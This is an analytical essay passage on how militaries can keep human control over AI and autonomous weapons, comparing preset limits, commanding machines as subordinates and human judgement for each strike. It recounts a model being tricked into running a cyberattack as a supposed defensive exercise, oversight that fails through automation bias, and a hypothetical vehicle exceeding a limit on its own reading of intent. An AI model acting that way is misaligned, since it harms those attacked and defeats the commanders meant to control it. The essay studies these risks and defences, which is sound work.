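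Annett and Giordano say that risk grows when people disengage, not simply because autonomy increases. They want the level of autonomy to be adjustable, with more human involvement when the risk is high and more autonomy when time is short. At every level, a person would have to approve certain steps at defined escalation thresholds. But they don't say who moves a system from one level to another, or how it moves back. They would also need a way to handle cases that are both high-risk and urgent, such as a missile attack on a fleet, where their criteria conflict.

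### Synthesized command and control

The scale is part of a larger model that the two researchers call synthesized command and control, or SYNTHComm. The model has changed considerably in less than a year.

*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Annett and Giordano, 2025) gives the clearest account of who does what. Engineers write the basic logic, commanders define the mission and its ethical boundaries, and supervisors in the field stay in contact with the system. Any anomaly in its logic, sensors or behaviour must produce a signal that a person can recognise early enough to prevent harm. The supervisor can then override or halt the system, which also has automatic cutoffs. Software that sorts intelligence gets more latitude, but a person must approve the choice of target and the attack. Annett and Giordano accept that this would take more time.

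By February the focus had moved to how authority should change during an operation. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, Annett (2026) argues that authority should move between positions in, on and "near" the loop as tempo, uncertainty and escalation risk change. A person near the loop shapes the machine's goals and thresholds and can move to either of the other positions when needed.

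In May, Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* carried a version by the same two researchers in which software handles much of the adjustment. They now call the usual demand for human approval of lethal force "as obvious as it is wrong". Like the E-International Relations essay on decision points, they argue that a machine's earlier choices can leave the person little to decide. They would put the commander's intent into the software beforehand, so that intent limits every step.

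They describe this with an idea from signal processing. A function A(*f*) represents the machine's behaviour, separated into parts by how quickly they change. Low frequencies represent lasting elements such as intent and policy limits, and high frequencies represent quick reactions to local events. A second function, W(*f*), weights each part, and applying it to A(*f*) produces the machine's actual behaviour, S(*f*). It works like a stereo equaliser, which can turn down the treble and leave the bass alone. As conditions change faster, the weights give the machine's own reactions more influence.

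In this version, software changes the level of authority according to context, confidence and risk, using weights and transition conditions that people set in advance. The essay contains no procedure for taking authority back during an operation. The mathematics is also only a rough outline. Annett and Giordano define S(*f*) as the resulting behaviour in their text but label it "supervisory constraints" in their diagram. They also never show how an order such as "hold the bridge until noon" would become a set of weights.

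This solution moves the commander's influence to the design stage, where it starts to resemble preset limits, but these limits can tighten or loosen by degrees while the machine is working.

### Grip

Pritchard, a US Army major, had already proposed in *Artificial Intelligence and Operational Art* (2019) that commanders should deliberately change a machine's authority. Pritchard calls the relationship between a commander and an autonomous system "grip", because people hold a tool differently for different jobs. Grip depends on how freely the machine may act and how much of the operation it may design.

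Under a fully closed grip, the machine analyses and recommends within a human plan, and a person approves its actions. Under a semi-closed grip, the machine designs the operation and may propose reorganising the forces, but a person still decides. Under a semi-open grip, people design the operation and the machine carries it out by itself, but it does not interpret the commander's intent. Under a fully open grip, the machine designs the operation and carries it out.

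Pritchard expected semi-open grip to become the most common. This grip is close to what Petraeus and Flanagan propose, since the machine acts alone within a plan people made. The rescue vehicle went further when it used the commander's purpose to justify exceeding a limit.

In this model the commander changes the grip, or how tightly the machines are controlled, usually at a decision point the staff has planned for. Signs that a change may be needed include a drop in tempo, a loss of initiative to the enemy, or jamming. Before the operation, the commander tells the staff the conditions for a change. The staff then advises when those conditions are likely to occur, and the commander weighs trust against risk. Grip can differ across a battlefield, so machines at the front might act freely while those hunting bypassed enemy troops in the rear need more supervision.

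A commander takes authority back by moving to a more closed grip, but this requires a working link to the machine. Pritchard therefore distinguishes "fail-safe" machines, which shut down or enter a safe mode when they lose contact with headquarters, from "fail-deadly" ones, which keep fighting until the enemy destroys them. He expected the most senior commanders to have authority over that choice. He also wrote that lethal force is not approved in advance under any form of grip, and that a senior commander or national authorities would probably decide when a machine could use it.

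Pritchard predicted that commanders facing an enemy with comparable AI would tend towards more open forms of grip, so that their decision cycle did not fall behind the enemy's. If so, they would loosen control when a mistake could spread fastest.

### Qualifying agents like soldiers

Cody Nichols, a US Air Force cyber officer, approaches the problem as one of personnel management. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (2026), he objects mainly to the word "use", because people use tools but command subordinates. He proposes organising AI agents into units under human commanders, testing them on real missions and recording what they are qualified to do.

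Nichols notes that the June 2026 presidential memorandum ordered changes to Directive 3000.09 so that autonomous systems "respect the chain of command". He argues that respect implies the discretion to break a rule, which subordinates have and tools lack. One verb in a policy document is weak support for that conclusion. His comparison with mine-detecting dogs is more useful. The US Army classes the dogs as specialised detection tools but still gives dog teams missions and tracks their readiness, so a force can apply the practices of command to machines without first settling whether they are tools or subordinates.

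Those practices include judging each agent task by task, because general ability is a poor guide. Nichols cites results from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. An officer who saw only the first result would probably trust the model with the second task.

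Under Nichols's proposal, officials would certify an agent for a particular mission, and the commander would then decide how much authority it gets. Further trust would depend on how the agent performs when it is cut off from headquarters. The commander could restrict its tools, use a kill switch or remove it from the mission. Nichols proposes year-long trials, each staffed by ten people, with agents filling the other positions. The trials would start with intelligence and cyber operations and stop short of physical force.

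Nichols's practical experience comes from a hobby. Since 2023 he has used dozens of agents, running on computers in his basement, to look for underpriced AI hardware to buy. They keep working within his intent when he is unreachable, and he says he learned to convey that intent by failing at it first. He admits that this experience does not carry over to combat. His agents can lose his money, and nobody but him audits them.

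### When to take authority back

A flight test offers a small example of withdrawing authority from an AI agent. In War on the Rocks' *A Rulebook for Surprises*, a test pilot describes supervising a collaborative combat aircraft, an AI-controlled jet designed to work with crewed fighters. On the first live flight with the shared autonomy software in one of these aircraft, the agent had to hold a height and speed inside a mapped area and choose which way to turn. When it made an inappropriate turn, the pilot commanded a heading the team had planned beforehand, which reduced the chance of another unexpected turn and a collision.

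The pilot knew what the agent was supposed to do, had a safe heading ready, could take over at once and had an expert on call. The pilot does not expect any of these controlled conditions in combat.

Discretion also makes malfunctions harder to recognize. Under preset limits, the operator can treat any action outside the limits as a fault. But a commander gives a subordinate discretion partly so that it can find solutions nobody anticipated, so an unexpected action may be a good one. The pilot says the Air Force has no guidance that teaches operators to tell a clever action from a malfunction. Operators under stress will tend to reject whatever they don't understand, and the agent will then be little more useful than an ordinary drone.

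The pilot's remedy is a manual that uses probabilities to rate risk by how hard a task is for the agent, and accounts for how much attention the operator can spare. If a patrol area loses one corner, a human pilot adjusts easily, but an agent trained in a rectangular area may cut across the closed corner to cover more ground. A commander could therefore narrow the agent's authority when the area changes shape, before the agent does anything surprising. The change in shape is a better warning sign than the operator's unease because the operator can check it against what the agent learned in training.

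### What discretion adds to preset limits

Everyone who wants to command machines as subordinates still sets limits. The rescue vehicle had its 5% threshold, and Nichols wants mission orders to include abort criteria and escalation thresholds. The approaches differ in how the machine responds to events the order doesn't cover. Under the corridor order, a drone that met something unexpected would hold its fire and report, whereas a machine with discretion would infer what its commander was trying to achieve and might act on that.

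Preset limits and mission command also treat experience differently. A preset limit depends on the mission, so a drone that has flown a hundred clean missions gets the same corridor as a new one unless the commander rewrites the order. Under mission command, a subordinate who has done well usually gets more discretion next time. Extending this practice to machines could make a force more flexible, but it could also give a machine more discretion because of a run of easy missions. The record therefore has to show how difficult the tasks were and whether the machine was out of contact when it did them.

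### Confidence in place of trust

The main objection is that mission command depends on trust in both directions. A captain who abandons a plan to serve its purpose counts on the colonel's support even if that choice goes wrong. The colonel relies on the captain having the same training, and often on years of shared experience. Mutual trust is a principle in five of the six Western doctrines that Hepworth and colleagues compare. They cite a 2020 assessment for the Association of the United States Army in which Robert Bunker concluded that this principle does not apply to machines. On whether shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative apply, his answer was "yes and no".

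Hepworth and colleagues agree that a machine cannot trust anyone, but they argue that the commander needs only confidence, meaning a justified expectation that the machine will behave reliably within defined bounds. In the rescue, this confidence comes from months of training, testing and certification before the operation. They say this one-way trust may be enough there, as long as the vehicle is reliable and people keep overseeing it.

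They also change all four of Bunker's mixed answers to "yes", partly on the basis of the vignette. But the vehicle in the vignette understands its orders because they wrote it that way, so the story illustrates what a machine would need to do without showing that a real one would do it. Elsewhere they acknowledge that existing research on shared understanding has "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined" a machine's understanding.

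Their reply works well for the captain's side of the relationship, because a machine has no career to protect and so doesn't need a colonel's support before it takes a risk. Shared training is harder to replace on the colonel's side, where it helps the colonel predict what the captain will do in a situation they have never discussed. Mission command exists for those situations, but a certificate covers only what someone thought to test. The METR results also show that success at a hard task may not predict success at an easy one.

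Soldiers may also come to trust a machine for the wrong reasons. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that always stays close to the platoon sergeant. The platoon might start to treat it like a loyal dog, when it stays close only because a quirk in its training makes it favour familiar data. This behaviour would not be evidence of how the vehicle would act under fire.

Machines have one advantage over people in that tests on one copy of a model provide evidence about every agent that runs it, while a colonel has to get to know each captain separately. But the copies also share any hidden flaw, and Nichols warns that they can all fail together. Retraining can also change a model's behaviour, so he would require technical officers to recertify a model whenever a commander retrains it.

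## The case for keeping a person's judgement in each use of force

Engineers certify a machine, and commanders write its limits, before anyone knows exactly what it will find. Supporters of the third proposal want a person to judge each attack once its facts are known. They would let the commander delegate that decision to a captain or a targeting officer, but not to software.

The strongest version of the proposal requires a person to understand each strike well enough to have a reason for approving or refusing it, and requires the force to attack no faster than its people can make these judgements. Without the second requirement, a force could have a person review each strike but give them only four seconds to decide.

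Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists three decisions that armed forces are now making with AI: the choice of target, the kind of force, and the weight given to likely civilian harm. Software is easiest to test on part of the first, such as whether a vehicle is a tank, because its output can be checked against a correct answer. There is no such answer for how to weigh harm to civilians. If a strike on a command post would probably kill four people in the next building, someone has to judge how valuable destroying the post would be at that point in the fighting.

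People can also act on evidence that their orders didn't anticipate. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a hearing in the US House of Representatives on 16 September 2026, opened with an example from Iraq. In 2004 Nick Ellison, an Army squad leader on a census patrol in Kirkuk, came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. According to Military Times, he made eye contact with one of them, saw panic, and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's marriage. A machine ordered to strike anyone firing a machine gun near the patrol would have struck the brothers.

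One well-chosen story can't show how often soldiers get such moments right, and Ramos, who supports this proposal, once authorised fire on the wrong location. Ellison was also close enough to see a face, while an officer in a headquarters who sees the same car as a box on a screen has much less to judge by. The example therefore supports judgement by someone with a good view of the target more than human approval in general.

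### What an approval button leaves out

Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She said the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system's recommendation. She gave Ukraine as an example of AI cutting decision times from hours to minutes. She also questioned whether someone supervising several systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and stop it before it did harm.

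Any one of these gaps makes approval meaningless, even with a person in the loop. One analyst may have ten minutes to study a recommendation but see only a blurred image and a confidence score. A second may have the full intelligence file but only eight seconds to read it. A third may have the file and the time, but work in a headquarters where approving takes one click and refusing means explaining the delay to a colonel.

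The Economist's *Model major-general* (2024) quotes Article 36, an advocacy group, which describes commanders who approve suggested targets "without cognitive clarity or awareness". It also reports that in April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine claimed that Israeli forces were using an AI tool called Lavender to identify thousands of Palestinians as targets, and that operators gave its output only cursory scrutiny before ordering strikes. The Israeli military replied that Lavender was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence. The Economist concluded that, if the report was accurate, the fault lay with over-expansive rules of engagement and lax operators rather than with the software. This conclusion supports Mysyshyn's point, because those operators had the power to refuse.

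Careless operators are only part of the reason human oversight fails. *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) argues that incentives, automation bias, political resistance to accountability, geopolitical pressure and the opacity of the systems can undermine oversight that nominally satisfies a human-in-the-loop requirement. More training for operators would address automation bias but do little about a headquarters that rewards officers for the number of targets they approve.

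Whether a person could meaningfully assess what they approved is a better test of their judgement than whether they had a button to press. A March 2026 white paper in NATO's lessons-learned portal reportedly proposes this test under the heading "automation momentum". A search did not find the paper or establish its author or its standing within NATO, so the proposal is not evidence of the alliance's position.

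The proposed American law could fail the same test. In July 2026 three members of Congress from both parties introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. According to *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would bar the US military from using AI-enabled weapons for strikes meant to kill unless there is "meaningful human oversight or a human decision-maker in the loop". If the "or" means that a decision-maker in the loop is enough, the officer with eight seconds would satisfy the law.

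### Finding out whether anyone judged

Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned at the hearing that AI can compress the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it, until it becomes difficult to determine whether meaningful human discernment took place before a strike. A record of when an officer approved a strike doesn't show whether the officer had studied the target for an hour or pressed the button by reflex.

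A strike on the first day of the US war with Iran shows how little outsiders can establish. On 28 February 2026, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports that at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12. US military investigators have said American forces were probably responsible, but the Pentagon has not released its findings.

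The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The building had been inside the compound until a wall was built sometime between 2013 and 2016. By the time of the strike, the school had its own website and was active on social media. In a March letter quoted by Common Dreams, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used Maven Smart System to identify the school as a target. They also asked whether people review the output of such systems and "at what point".

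There is no public evidence that AI helped to select the school. If an out-of-date record was the cause, either software or a tired analyst could have repeated the error. A useful human check would have required someone with time to look beyond the target file, because a person who only confirmed that the coordinates matched the file would have approved the strike.

Klasing wants the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties to state whether AI contributed to an incident, which current law does not specifically require. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment called for data on whether AI-assisted systems identified their targets correctly. The department may struggle to provide either. In May its inspector general found that the office had lost or reassigned staff working on civilian harm, that it had stopped funding a platform for the data, and that a senior committee no longer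 met.

### How a system fails

Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the hearing that the debate should cover more than how autonomous a system is. He would also ask whether it relies on statistical inference, what happens when it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions.

Judged by these questions, a less autonomous system can be riskier than a more autonomous one, the reverse of the usual ranking. A ship's gun that fires at any object approaching faster than a set speed is highly autonomous, but its engineers can state in advance what will make it fire. Other software only recommends targets, based on patterns it has learned from thousands of images, and fires nothing itself. But Chapa said that statistical systems can produce very different outputs from small changes in their inputs, and that it can be hard to reconstruct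 why the more complex ones recommended something. Computer scientist Stuart Russell told The Economist that someone could print patterns on lampposts that would make a weapon identify them as tanks.

Where a system is used matters as much as how it is designed. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that nobody can reliably predict how these models will behave in conditions unlike their training data, because developers train them rather than program them. The group is most concerned about proposals to move autonomous targeting from air defence, where conditions are constrained, to ground operations and cities.

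Errors can also build up between systems. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, interviewed in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, describes a series of algorithms that feed into one another, each with its own flaws. Suppose one model detects vehicles, a second identifies their type and a third predicts which are hostile. If each is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only about 86% of the time. The officer may see only the third model's confidence score.

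Chapa's questions also complicate the third proposal. If the way a system fails is what matters, there is less reason to demand equal scrutiny of every use of force. A drone hunting warships in an empty sea needs less scrutiny than software that picks out individual people in a city. The Economist similarly argues that a highly autonomous drone may pose few problems if its behaviour is well understood and it operates among known military targets with no civilians nearby.

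Mysyshyn's proposed tests would cover the person and the machine together. They would examine bias, reliability, the protection of civilians, whether operators can interrupt the system under realistic time pressure, and whether investigators can trace its decisions. A force that ran such tests would learn how many recommendations an officer can properly assess in an hour, and could set its rate of attack to match.

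### Fitting the tempo to the people

Most armed forces are moving the other way. NATO Allied Command Transformation, the alliance's headquarters for modernisation, says its planned targeting system will speed up analysis while "ensuring human judgment remains the ultimate authority". It also says the system can let smaller staffs track and validate more targets. If a staff is cut in half and handles twice as many targets, each target gets a quarter of the human attention it had before. Better software might make each minute of that attention more useful, but NATO would have to test that, because an officer's signature alone does not make human judgement the ultimate authority.

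Yossi Sariel, who later became known as the head of an elite Israeli intelligence unit, wrote in 2021 that people and machines working together could generate "thousands of new targets every day" in a war. He saw the people who approve targets as a bottleneck. The third proposal would keep this bottleneck deliberately, so that a person judges each use of force.

The burden of keeping a person's judgement in each use of force depends on the kind of target. For buildings, bridges and other fixed targets, a force can add reviewers. The American campaign in Iran averaged about 340 strikes a day, on Lacey's figures. If a qualified officer spent 20 minutes on each, the work would take 113 hours a day, or about 15 officers on eight-hour shifts. Twenty minutes is only an illustration, and a difficult case could take days, but even an hour per strike would need 43 officers, a small number for a force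 able to fly such a campaign. The delay would also do little harm if officers reviewed targets the day before the strikes.

Moving targets are much harder. If a rocket launcher stops for three minutes and a proper review takes ten, more reviewers won't help, and the force has to let the launcher go or decide with less information. Under the strict version of the proposal, the force would let it go, and its rockets might then kill soldiers or civilians on the commander's own side. Supporters should admit this, because if requiring judgement never lets a target escape, the requirement probably isn't slowing attacks down.

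How often this happens is disputed. A British officer told The Economist that in conventional wars "there's just about always time for somebody to say yes or no", though the article added that this might not hold in a high-intensity war with Russia or China. Understanding the question also takes much longer than saying yes or no.

A slower tempo can also give commanders time to de-escalate a crisis. Small Wars Journal (2026) warns that if fully autonomous weapons are already appearing in combat, shorter decision times will leave far less room for deliberate de-escalation. The formation discussed earlier, which stops after a set number of strikes, would give a commander that room at intervals. Having a person judge each strike would provide it throughout, but would slow operations more.

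### The authority gap

Burak Oktenli, who researches how organisations govern autonomous systems, has written for West Point's Modern War Institute about how approval fails when machines act quickly. He describes a gap between the authority a commander holds and the authority a machine exercises in the seconds before anyone can intervene, and he attributes it to three features of operations at machine speed.

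A weapon can act before the person supervising it has finished reviewing the action. Suppose a drone can strike eight seconds after finding a target, while the supervising officer needs 20 seconds to check the image. If the drone acts unless someone stops it, it strikes while the officer is still looking. The officer hasn't approved the strike and the drone has no authority of its own, so nobody with authority has decided to strike, even though a person was on the loop throughout. Oktenli writes that the commander "owns the consequence but never owned the decision".

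Petraeus and Flanagan would reply that the commander made the decision hours earlier by setting the limits. That answer works if the limits were meant to authorise the strike without further review, but not if the force told its commander, its government or the public that the officer's review was the safeguard.

AI agents can also cause harm through a series of steps that each look harmless. An agent might move to one place, scan another and open a file, all of which it is permitted to do. A supervisor who checks these actions one by one may never see that together they lead to harm.

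The third feature is that an enemy can trick a system into doing what it would otherwise refuse to do. In November 2025 an AI developer disclosed a cyberattack on about thirty organisations. Attackers linked to a state had tricked a capable model into treating the attack as an authorised defensive exercise. The model carried out most of the attack, and people intervened at only a handful of points. Oktenli concludes that safeguards built into a model share the model's blind spots.

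His remedy is to build the machine so that it can act only with the commander's authority. A mechanism outside the AI model would check whether each action is authorised. It would preferably be based in hardware the model does not control, so that misleading the model would not be enough to release a weapon.

Before any high-stakes action, the machine would have to wait up to a fixed time for authorisation and abort if none arrived. With a 30-second limit, the drone in the example waits until the officer finishes checking at 20 seconds, then strikes or stands down. If the officer is busy or the enemy jams the link, the drone aborts when the 30 seconds are up. The corridor order also treated silence as refusal, and this proposal would extend that rule to every irreversible attack.

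The machine's freedom to act would depend on what its action could affect. It could collect more data or change position by itself, but a munition about to strike near protected civilian buildings would need a person's explicit authorisation. The machine would also refer the decision to a person if it had less reason to trust its data, or if its proposed action did not match its own assessment. In every case, it would act, hand over to a person, hold, or abort.

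Oktenli opposes slowing autonomous systems to human speed because he thinks that would give the advantage to an enemy who doesn't. But his waiting period slows them for the highest-stakes attacks. He disagrees with the third proposal about how many attacks belong in that category. He would let machines run fast elsewhere, while a strict supporter of human judgement would count every use of force as high-stakes.

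The mechanism closes the first gap well and helps with the third, but it is weaker against the second because a check at the point of action covers only a single step unless someone also designs it to follow the sequence. It also guarantees only that an authorisation arrived. An officer with 40 requests on the screen, each about to expire, has a strong reason to approve them all, so Oktenli's design needs Mysyshyn's conditions too. The article describes no trial of the mechanism.

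### If machines make fewer mistakes

Keith Dear, a former Royal Air Force officer who was working for the technology company Fujitsu in 2024, challenges the third proposal on moral grounds. He told The Economist that if machines produce fewer false positives and false negatives than people, "particularly under pressure, it would be unethical not to delegate authority". A false positive here means mistaking something else for a target, and a false negative means missing a real target. If a commander knows that people will mistakenly kill more civilians than a machine would, but still insists that people make the decisions, the commander is putting a clear conscience ahead of those civilians' lives.

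People are a low standard to beat, because they get frightened and tired and fire at the wrong house. Another former British officer conceded to The Economist that a drone might fail to recognise an attempt to surrender, but pointed out that nobody can surrender to intense shellfire either.

Tamir Hayman, a general who led Israeli military intelligence until 2021, accepts Dear's premise for many tasks but rejects his conclusion. He said that in most tests comparing humans and machines, the machine was "far, far, far more accurate", but that when it errs, it makes "horrible mistakes" that could lead to traumatic events. Although he finds the gain in speed tempting, he therefore opposes automating strikes, and he warns that doing so could breach international law. The article gives no figures for the tests and doesn't describe the tasks, so his claim about accuracy rests on his word.

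The two men are measuring different things. Suppose people misidentify 50 targets in every 1,000 and a machine misidentifies 10. If each mistake kills two civilians on average, people cause 100 deaths and the machine causes 20. But if the machine's average mistake kills more than ten civilians, the machine does more harm even though it makes a fifth as many mistakes. This could happen if many copies of a model repeat an error before anyone notices, or if the model confuses things that no person would.

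Dear could answer that a careful test would count deaths as well as mistakes. That is right in principle, but a trial can easily miss rare disasters. If a machine makes a disastrous error once in 10,000 strikes, a trial of 1,000 strikes has about a 90% chance of containing none. The trial would also have to resemble the next war, including an enemy who is looking for the machine's weaknesses.

The type of error matters too. International lawyer Noam Lubell said in 2024 that existing systems could not tell a short soldier with a real gun from a child with a toy one, or a wounded soldier slumped over a rifle from a sniper. AI has improved a great deal since then, so his examples need retesting. Palmer Luckey, whose company Anduril sells autonomous weapons, points instead to landing craft in the Taiwan Strait, and argues that a missile launcher's visual, electronic and thermal signature is almost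 impossible to mistake. He concedes that AI will be least relevant in urban warfare like that in Gaza. A low error rate at sea therefore doesn't justify delegation in a city.

Soldiers have judged for themselves whether Dear's condition is met. In an interview in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, a researcher reports that Ukrainian units had drones that could find and strike a target alone, but still let a person intervene because there were too many false positives. That practice may be changing. The record of the September hearing includes a New York Times report from August 2026 headlined "A Drone Killed Three Ukrainians. It Was Guided Entirely by A.I." Someone's willingness to use the technology in such an attack is not evidence that it makes fewer mistakes than people do.

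Dear's phrase "under pressure" is also open to the reply that some pressure comes from a commander who wants more targets by morning, rather than from the enemy. In that case, a fair comparison is between a machine acting alone and a person who has that machine's advice and enough time to use it. Hayman's position depends on the person and machine together doing better than either would alone. They will if the person can recognise the horrible mistakes in time, but experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt that people always can.

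Some supporters would keep a person in the decision even if a machine did less harm by every measure. The announcement of the House bill includes the principle that no machine should ever have the power to decide by itself to kill a human being. Better error rates can't refute that principle, but anyone who holds it has to accept that some people may die whom a machine would have spared. Hayman's argument is easier to defend today because it rests only on the weaker claim that nobody has yet measured the worst errors.

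### The exception for missile defence

Many supporters of human judgement make an exception for defence against incoming missiles and drones. At the hearing, Feldstein listed prioritising responses to drones and ballistic missiles as one of AI's useful roles. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* describes Ukraine's Octopus interceptor, which doesn't need a person's approval for each intercept, and argues that requiring approval during a saturation attack could lead to more deaths.

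A short deadline can't by itself justify the exception for missile defence, or the exception would cover any fast attack. In missile defence, the enemy has also fired already, so the defender can't gain time by slowing down. The target is normally an object with nobody aboard, and few other things in the sky look like a missile heading for a ship. Oktenli's rule that a machine should abort when no answer arrives protects people on the ground from a mistaken strike, but it would let a missile through to a ship under attack.

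People still have to decide when to switch the defence to automatic, which directions it may fire in and how to keep airliners and friendly aircraft out of the area, and then watch for the moment to switch it off. These are preset limits, so here the third proposal uses the same method as the first. The exception does not cover a counter-attack on the launcher, because that attack is aimed at a place with people in it.

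## How much time commanders really have

In missile defence the enemy sets the deadline, but few other military decisions are like that. A deadline can also come from a failed radio link, a target about to move, or the pace the commander's own side has chosen.

The three proposals make different assumptions about how often these deadlines leave time to consult a person. Preset limits assume that a machine will often have no time, or no way, to ask. Commanding machines as subordinates assumes that they can sometimes ask. Keeping a person's judgement in each use of force assumes that there is usually time for a proper review, or that the military can accept losing the target when there isn't.

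| Task | Rough time to decide | What sets the limit | What could give the commander more time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | Seconds | The missile's speed and the range of detection | Earlier detection |
| Drone strike under jamming | None after the link fails | The lost link | Choosing the target before the link fails |
| Artillery fire at a gun that moves | Minutes | How long the gun stays | Finding the gun sooner |
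| Air campaign against fixed targets | Hours to months | The pace the attacker chooses | More reviewers, an earlier start or fewer strikes a day |
| Escalation | Usually hours or days | Politics and the enemy's next move | A pause in operations |

### From seconds to days

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 60 kilometres away, approaching at 1 kilometre a second. The missile would arrive in 60 seconds. The ship's interceptor flies at the same speed and must hit the missile at least 10 kilometres out. The missile reaches that point after 50 seconds and the interceptor needs 10 seconds to get there, so the crew must fire within 40 seconds. If they also want time for a second shot in case the first misses, and need five seconds to see the result, they must fire the first interceptor within 10 seconds of detection, which is too little time to consult anyone who isn't already watching the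 screen.

A propeller-driven attack drone flying at 180 km/h takes 20 minutes to cover 60 kilometres, which is plenty of time for one decision. If a hundred arrive together, one operator has 12 seconds for each. The case for automation against slow drones therefore depends on how many arrive at once. Extra operators, if the force had them, could relieve some of the pressure.

Jamming doesn't create a shortage of time in this sense, because an operator who has lost the link to a drone can't use an extra hour. But operators can often choose the target while the link still works and leave only the final approach to the drone.

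In artillery fights, software can give commanders more time. In a paper for the International Committee of the Red Cross, cited by The Economist, Arthur Holland Michel reports estimates that finding and analysing a target could take minutes instead of the hours it used to take. Suppose an enemy gun stays in place for ten minutes after firing. If the staff needs nine minutes to find it, the commander has one minute to decide and shoot. If software finds it in two, the commander has eight minutes and can use some of them to check what stands next to the gun.

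Decisions to escalate usually allow more time. In the Pentagon briefing transcribed in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026), General Dan Caine said that President Trump gave the final order to attack Iran at 3:38 p.m. Washington time on 27 February. The first strikes came more than nine and a half hours later, after a month of moving forces into the region. The president had time to reconsider but apparently did not plan to, since his order included the words "No aborts". Exceptions include warning of a nuclear attack and an exchange between two sides' autonomous systems.

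### A thousand targets in 24 hours

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of that campaign, Operation Epic Fury. If one officer had to approve 1,000 targets in 24 hours, the officer would have 86 seconds for each. Ten officers working in parallel would have about 14 minutes per target, and filling those ten posts around the clock in eight-hour shifts would take 30 people.

Even that assumes review starts when the bombing does. Caine described the first day as the culmination of "months, and in some cases, years" of planning against this set of targets. Ten officers working eight-hour days through the month of the build-up would have had nearly two and a half hours for each of 1,000 targets. Part of the shortage of time therefore comes from choices about staffing and pace.

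The attackers had reason to move this fast, since hitting everything at once preserves surprise and gives the enemy less time to move launchers and commanders. Officers could still review fixed targets beforehand, but they would have to recheck them shortly before the attack, because a review from January can be out of date by the end of February.

The later counts suggest that the first day's strikes depended heavily on preparation. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, reported striking more than 1,250 targets in two days, according to WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*. If that figure is comparable with the first-day count, which is also rounded, the second day added only about 250. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives about 6,000 for the first 13 days, or roughly 430 a day from the third day on.

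Years of planning didn't guarantee enough time to finalise targets. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation of the Minab school strike say the administration's demand for an overwhelming assault shortened that time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). They also blame gaps in information about the site, cuts in staff who protect civilians, and overreliance on AI. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that some personnel expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. That claim concerns how people checked the target and doesn't establish that software chose it. Palantir, which builds Maven, says it is not responsible for the underlying data.

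The school had been outside the compound wall for about a decade, so a reviewer could have found the error as easily weeks before the war as in the final hours of preparation. No Iranian action forced the deadline the officials describe.

### What Maven did in Iran

Some accounts say that Maven picked the thousand targets. They merge two separate reports.

One figure is the number of targets struck. Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026) puts it at "more than 1,000", based on fact sheets and statements by US military units. Caine gave the same number, and his prepared remarks credited planning and intelligence without mentioning Maven. The count includes targets from every source. It does not show how many of them AI helped to find, or how many other targets officers considered and rejected.

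The other report is about planning. In March 2026 The Washington Post's *Pentagon leverages AI in Iran strikes amid feud with Anthropic* quoted two unnamed people who said Maven, working with Claude, had suggested "hundreds of targets", ranked them by importance and supplied their coordinates. The article's opening, reprinted in The News International's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), said the military had used its most advanced AI to strike 1,000 targets in a day. India TV (2026), citing the Post, then wrote that the military had used the system "to identify and strike nearly 1,000 targets".

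The best-supported account is that Maven suggested and ranked hundreds of targets while officers were planning the war. Nobody has published how many of those were among the thousand. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, confirmed Maven's work in general terms. He said it combined intelligence into one picture, identified the unit best placed to strike and proposed how to attack. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how well Maven performed, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

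Several outside specialists think people could not have kept this pace without AI. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* calls the first day's tempo "unachievable by humans alone", and Craig Jones, a lecturer at Newcastle University, told Fortune (2026) that strikes at this scale and speed would have been impossible or almost impossible. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the first day as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but does not say which earlier campaign it is using for comparison. These informed judgements may be right about the work of preparing so many targets, but they do not measure what a larger staff could have done with months to prepare.

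Lacey's case for machine-run war used two speed multiples. CSIS attributes the same two to an anonymous official quoted in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, but in the opposite order, with a tenfold increase from computer vision and a further fivefold increase from language models.

### Twenty people and two thousand

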